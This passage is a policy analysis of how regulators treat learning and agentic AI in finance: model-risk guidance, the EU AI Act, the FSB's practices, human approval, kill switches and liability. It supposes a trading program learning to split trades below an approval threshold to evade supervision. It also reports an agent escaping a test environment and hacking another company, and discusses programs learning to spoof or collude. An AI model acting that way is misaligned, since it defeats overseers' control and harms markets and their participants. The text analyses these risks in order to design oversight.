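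In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had applied since 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the same guidance for national banks. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Banks won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, but they can still face action for unsafe practices or breaking the law.

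The guidance recommends that banks normally validate a model before first use, then monitor it and consider recalibrating or rebuilding it if its results get worse. How often they validate it depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The guidance covers ordinary machine learning, including a credit model that a bank refits each month. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. Banks are left to govern those systems through their wider risk management. An LLM that trades is therefore outside the guidance, and a reinforcement-learning trader might be hard to classify. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) mentions that the agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

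In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since May 2024, sets out the principles on recalibration. They apply to banks and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. They exclude hedge funds with learning strategies and many smaller lenders. MPs on the Treasury Committee have criticised UK regulators for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that exposes the public to serious harm. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority agreed in April 2026 to take steps in response.

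### The EU's rule for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act deals with continued learning most directly, but it covers little of finance. It classes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, and exempts AI that detects financial fraud. Trading algorithms aren't on the high-risk list. The duties for credit scoring were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027. The Act will cover a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly, so coverage may depend on whether learning counts as a change of design.

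Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. Lenders have this problem when they train their models only on data from applicants they accepted, or when their own interest rates cause some of the defaults in the training data.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act comes close to approving a system by limiting how it can change. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act, after a substantial modification. But changes don't count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment. A lender could specify there that its model will refit every month, that the weight on any one input can move by at most a fifth, and that the AUC must stay above 0.65. Monthly updates within those limits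 wouldn't need a new assessment.

The protection depends on how tight the limits are, because a provider that declares very wide limits can change almost anything. Providers assess credit-scoring systems themselves, with no outside body involved, so a supervisor may see bad limits only after the system is in use.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The FSB's 12 practices are voluntary and cover every kind of AI. Four concern how the whole firm is run, including the board's role and who is responsible for what. The other eight cover risk assessment for each use, model selection, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers.

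The June draft advises firms with models that update themselves to develop new tests as needed, monitor more often and tell the people affected about changes. If a firm can't explain a model well enough and extra controls can't make up for that, the draft suggests using a more explainable model or one without AI, even if it performs worse. This supports freezing some policies, since a frozen model is usually easier to examine.

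The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a new warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they get new tools or prompts. A new tool is therefore a good reason to review an agent again, even if its language model stays the same.

Industry groups want the practices to stay flexible. In its response to the draft, GFMA (2026), which represents financial-market firms, asked that neither the practices nor the case studies become prescriptive rules. Flexibility would suit firms that already have strong controls, but it would also let a firm with weak controls decide that very little applies to it.

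### Should a person approve each decision?

ETV Bharat's *Balancing Tech And Trust* (2026) reported in November that India's securities regulator, SEBI, would soon publish its guidelines and would not allow any company to rely solely on AI for critical decisions. SEBI's chairperson, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, also said that firms would have to disclose their use of AI and would be accountable for any irregularities it causes.

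The broker's numbers support Breeden's doubt that a person can realistically approve every agent action. If each of its 200 sales involves 390 child orders, the broker sends 78,000 orders a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each order can check 780 in a trading day, so the broker would need 100 reviewers. Even then, the price could move during each 30-second check.

The two positions are compatible if "critical" covers few decisions. SEBI could require a person to approve a new strategy, a higher loss limit or an agent's access to a new market, and leave each child order to the program. The positions conflict if "critical" includes every large trade, or any trade made during a crisis, because both mistakes and delays cost the most in those trades.

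Human approval works best when a reviewer can recognise the mistake. Anyone asked to confirm what Lobstar Wilde meant as a small gift would probably have noticed that it was the agent's entire holding. But a reviewer looking at one sale of crash insurance would see a normal trade at a normal price. People also get used to clicking "approve" when nearly every request is fine. The FSB's draft recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve whatever an agent proposes, and those who override it so often that there must be a deeper problem.

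A system can also learn to avoid approval. Suppose a person must approve any trade above $100,000, and waiting for approval usually makes the price worse. A program rewarded for good prices may learn to place trades of $99,000, even if nobody taught it to evade supervision. Applying the limit to the total traded over an hour or a day would close that gap, and a sudden cluster of trades just below the limit should trigger a review.

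The FSB's final guidance moved toward more human involvement, but not in every action. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a line from the draft about treating agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that they don't reason like humans. That was a sensible change, because a manager may trust an employee who has done well for a year, but an adaptive system may have changed since it produced its good results.

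### Stopping one system

Cancelling a program's orders is only the first part of stopping it. A market maker that stops trading still owns its inventory, and a bank that stops its hedging program still holds a hedge set for an earlier price. Each system therefore needs a safe state to fall back on as well as an off switch. The safe state could be TWAP for the selling program, the old written rules for a payment router, and a slow, supervised sale of inventory for a market maker.

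The FSB's draft describes kill switches that range from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. A gradual return is usually better when customers depend on the system. If a bank's fraud model malfunctions, switching it off could either block every card or let all fraudulent payments through.

The off switch also has to work without the agent's cooperation. CNA notes that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident didn't involve a financial system, but it is a good reason not to put the off switch in an agent's prompt. A broker can refuse the agent's orders, and a bank can cancel the agent's access to the account, whatever the agent does.

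### Stopping the whole market

A market-wide kill switch would deal with failures that no single firm can see. Breeden suggested that the Bank of England's simulation work with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore whether markets need something like this if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The Bank hasn't proposed a switch, though some headlines implied that it had.

Markets already have circuit breakers that don't depend on who or what is trading. US share trading pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. A pause gives people time to find out what is happening and to offer to buy. The flash crash of 2010 began to reverse after a five-second pause.

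But a pause can encourage the selling it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended the circuit breaker. One likely reason for the closures is that investors who expected the market to close rushed to sell first. A selling program could learn to do the same in a simulator that includes such closures, because it earns nothing that day from shares it hasn't sold when trading stops.

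Stopping only the AI systems could deepen a fall in prices, because they may be buying as well as selling. Suppose *k* in the earlier formula for a chain of selling is 0.6, so a 1% fall in price grows to 2.5%. If the AI systems do half of that selling, switching them off would cut *k* to 0.3. But if they also post 60% of the offers to buy, the remaining 40% would have to absorb every sale, and each sale would move the price 2.5 times as far. That would raise *k* to 0.75 and the total fall to 4%.

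It would also be hard to decide which systems to stop. EU trading venues require firms to flag orders that come from algorithms, but the flag doesn't show whether an algorithm learns. A halt for everyone avoids this problem and treats buyers and sellers alike, but nobody can raise cash or reduce a risk until trading resumes. A short pause for the whole market therefore looks more useful than a special switch for AI. Simulations could show whether a pause ends selling by adaptive systems or only delays it.

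### Who answers for a breach that nobody planned?

A program can learn to spoof even if nobody at the firm wanted it to, and whether that is illegal depends on the country. US law on futures trading defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. A prosecutor would struggle to show that the program intended to cancel its orders, and its owners may not have known what it was doing. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. EU regulators can impose civil penalties without proving intent, although criminal cases generally require it.

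A firm will find it harder to claim ignorance of its program's behaviour after a warning. If an exchange tells the firm that the program keeps cancelling large orders just after trading on the other side, and the firm leaves it running, the firm has knowingly allowed the behaviour to continue.

Competition law is harder to apply to learned collusion. US law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices", which usually involve some contact between firms. Both allow a firm to watch the market and adapt to its rivals independently. Dou and colleagues' programs couldn't communicate, and each was designed only to raise its own profit, so it's doubtful that either law would apply. If two firms agreed to use programs they knew would collude, that would be an ordinary conspiracy.

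The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning pricing algorithms that have the properties needed to sustain collusion, such as punishing a rival's price cut. Courts could look for these properties by reading the code or testing how the algorithm responds to different inputs, without having to decide intent. For a trading program, though, the result would depend on how much random trading the test included, because that determines whether the program learns to punish. An adaptive program might also have changed since the day in question.

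Making firms liable for the effect, whatever caused it, would give them the strongest reason to prevent it. But a court would need to know what prices would have been under competition, and that comparison can mislead, as it did with Tran and Yu's small language model. Strict liability could also push firms toward software whose harm is merely harder to measure.

A duty to test and supervise is easier to enforce. The SEC penalised Knight for weak controls without having to show that anyone meant to send the orders. A similar duty could require firms with learning strategies to test them for spoofing and for punishing rivals, keep every version, and act on warnings. If a careful firm still profited from collusion that its tests missed, a regulator could make it give up the profit without fining it.

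A firm that buys the system from a supplier keeps this responsibility. Under the FSB's draft, firms are accountable for AI that others built, although a contract can make the supplier cover some of the cost. Under the same draft, named people remain responsible even when machines do most of the monitoring. UK banks covered by SS1/23 must already give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. That manager can't predict every trade a learning system will make, but can reasonably be asked who set its limits, when anyone last checked them, and why the system was allowed to keep running.
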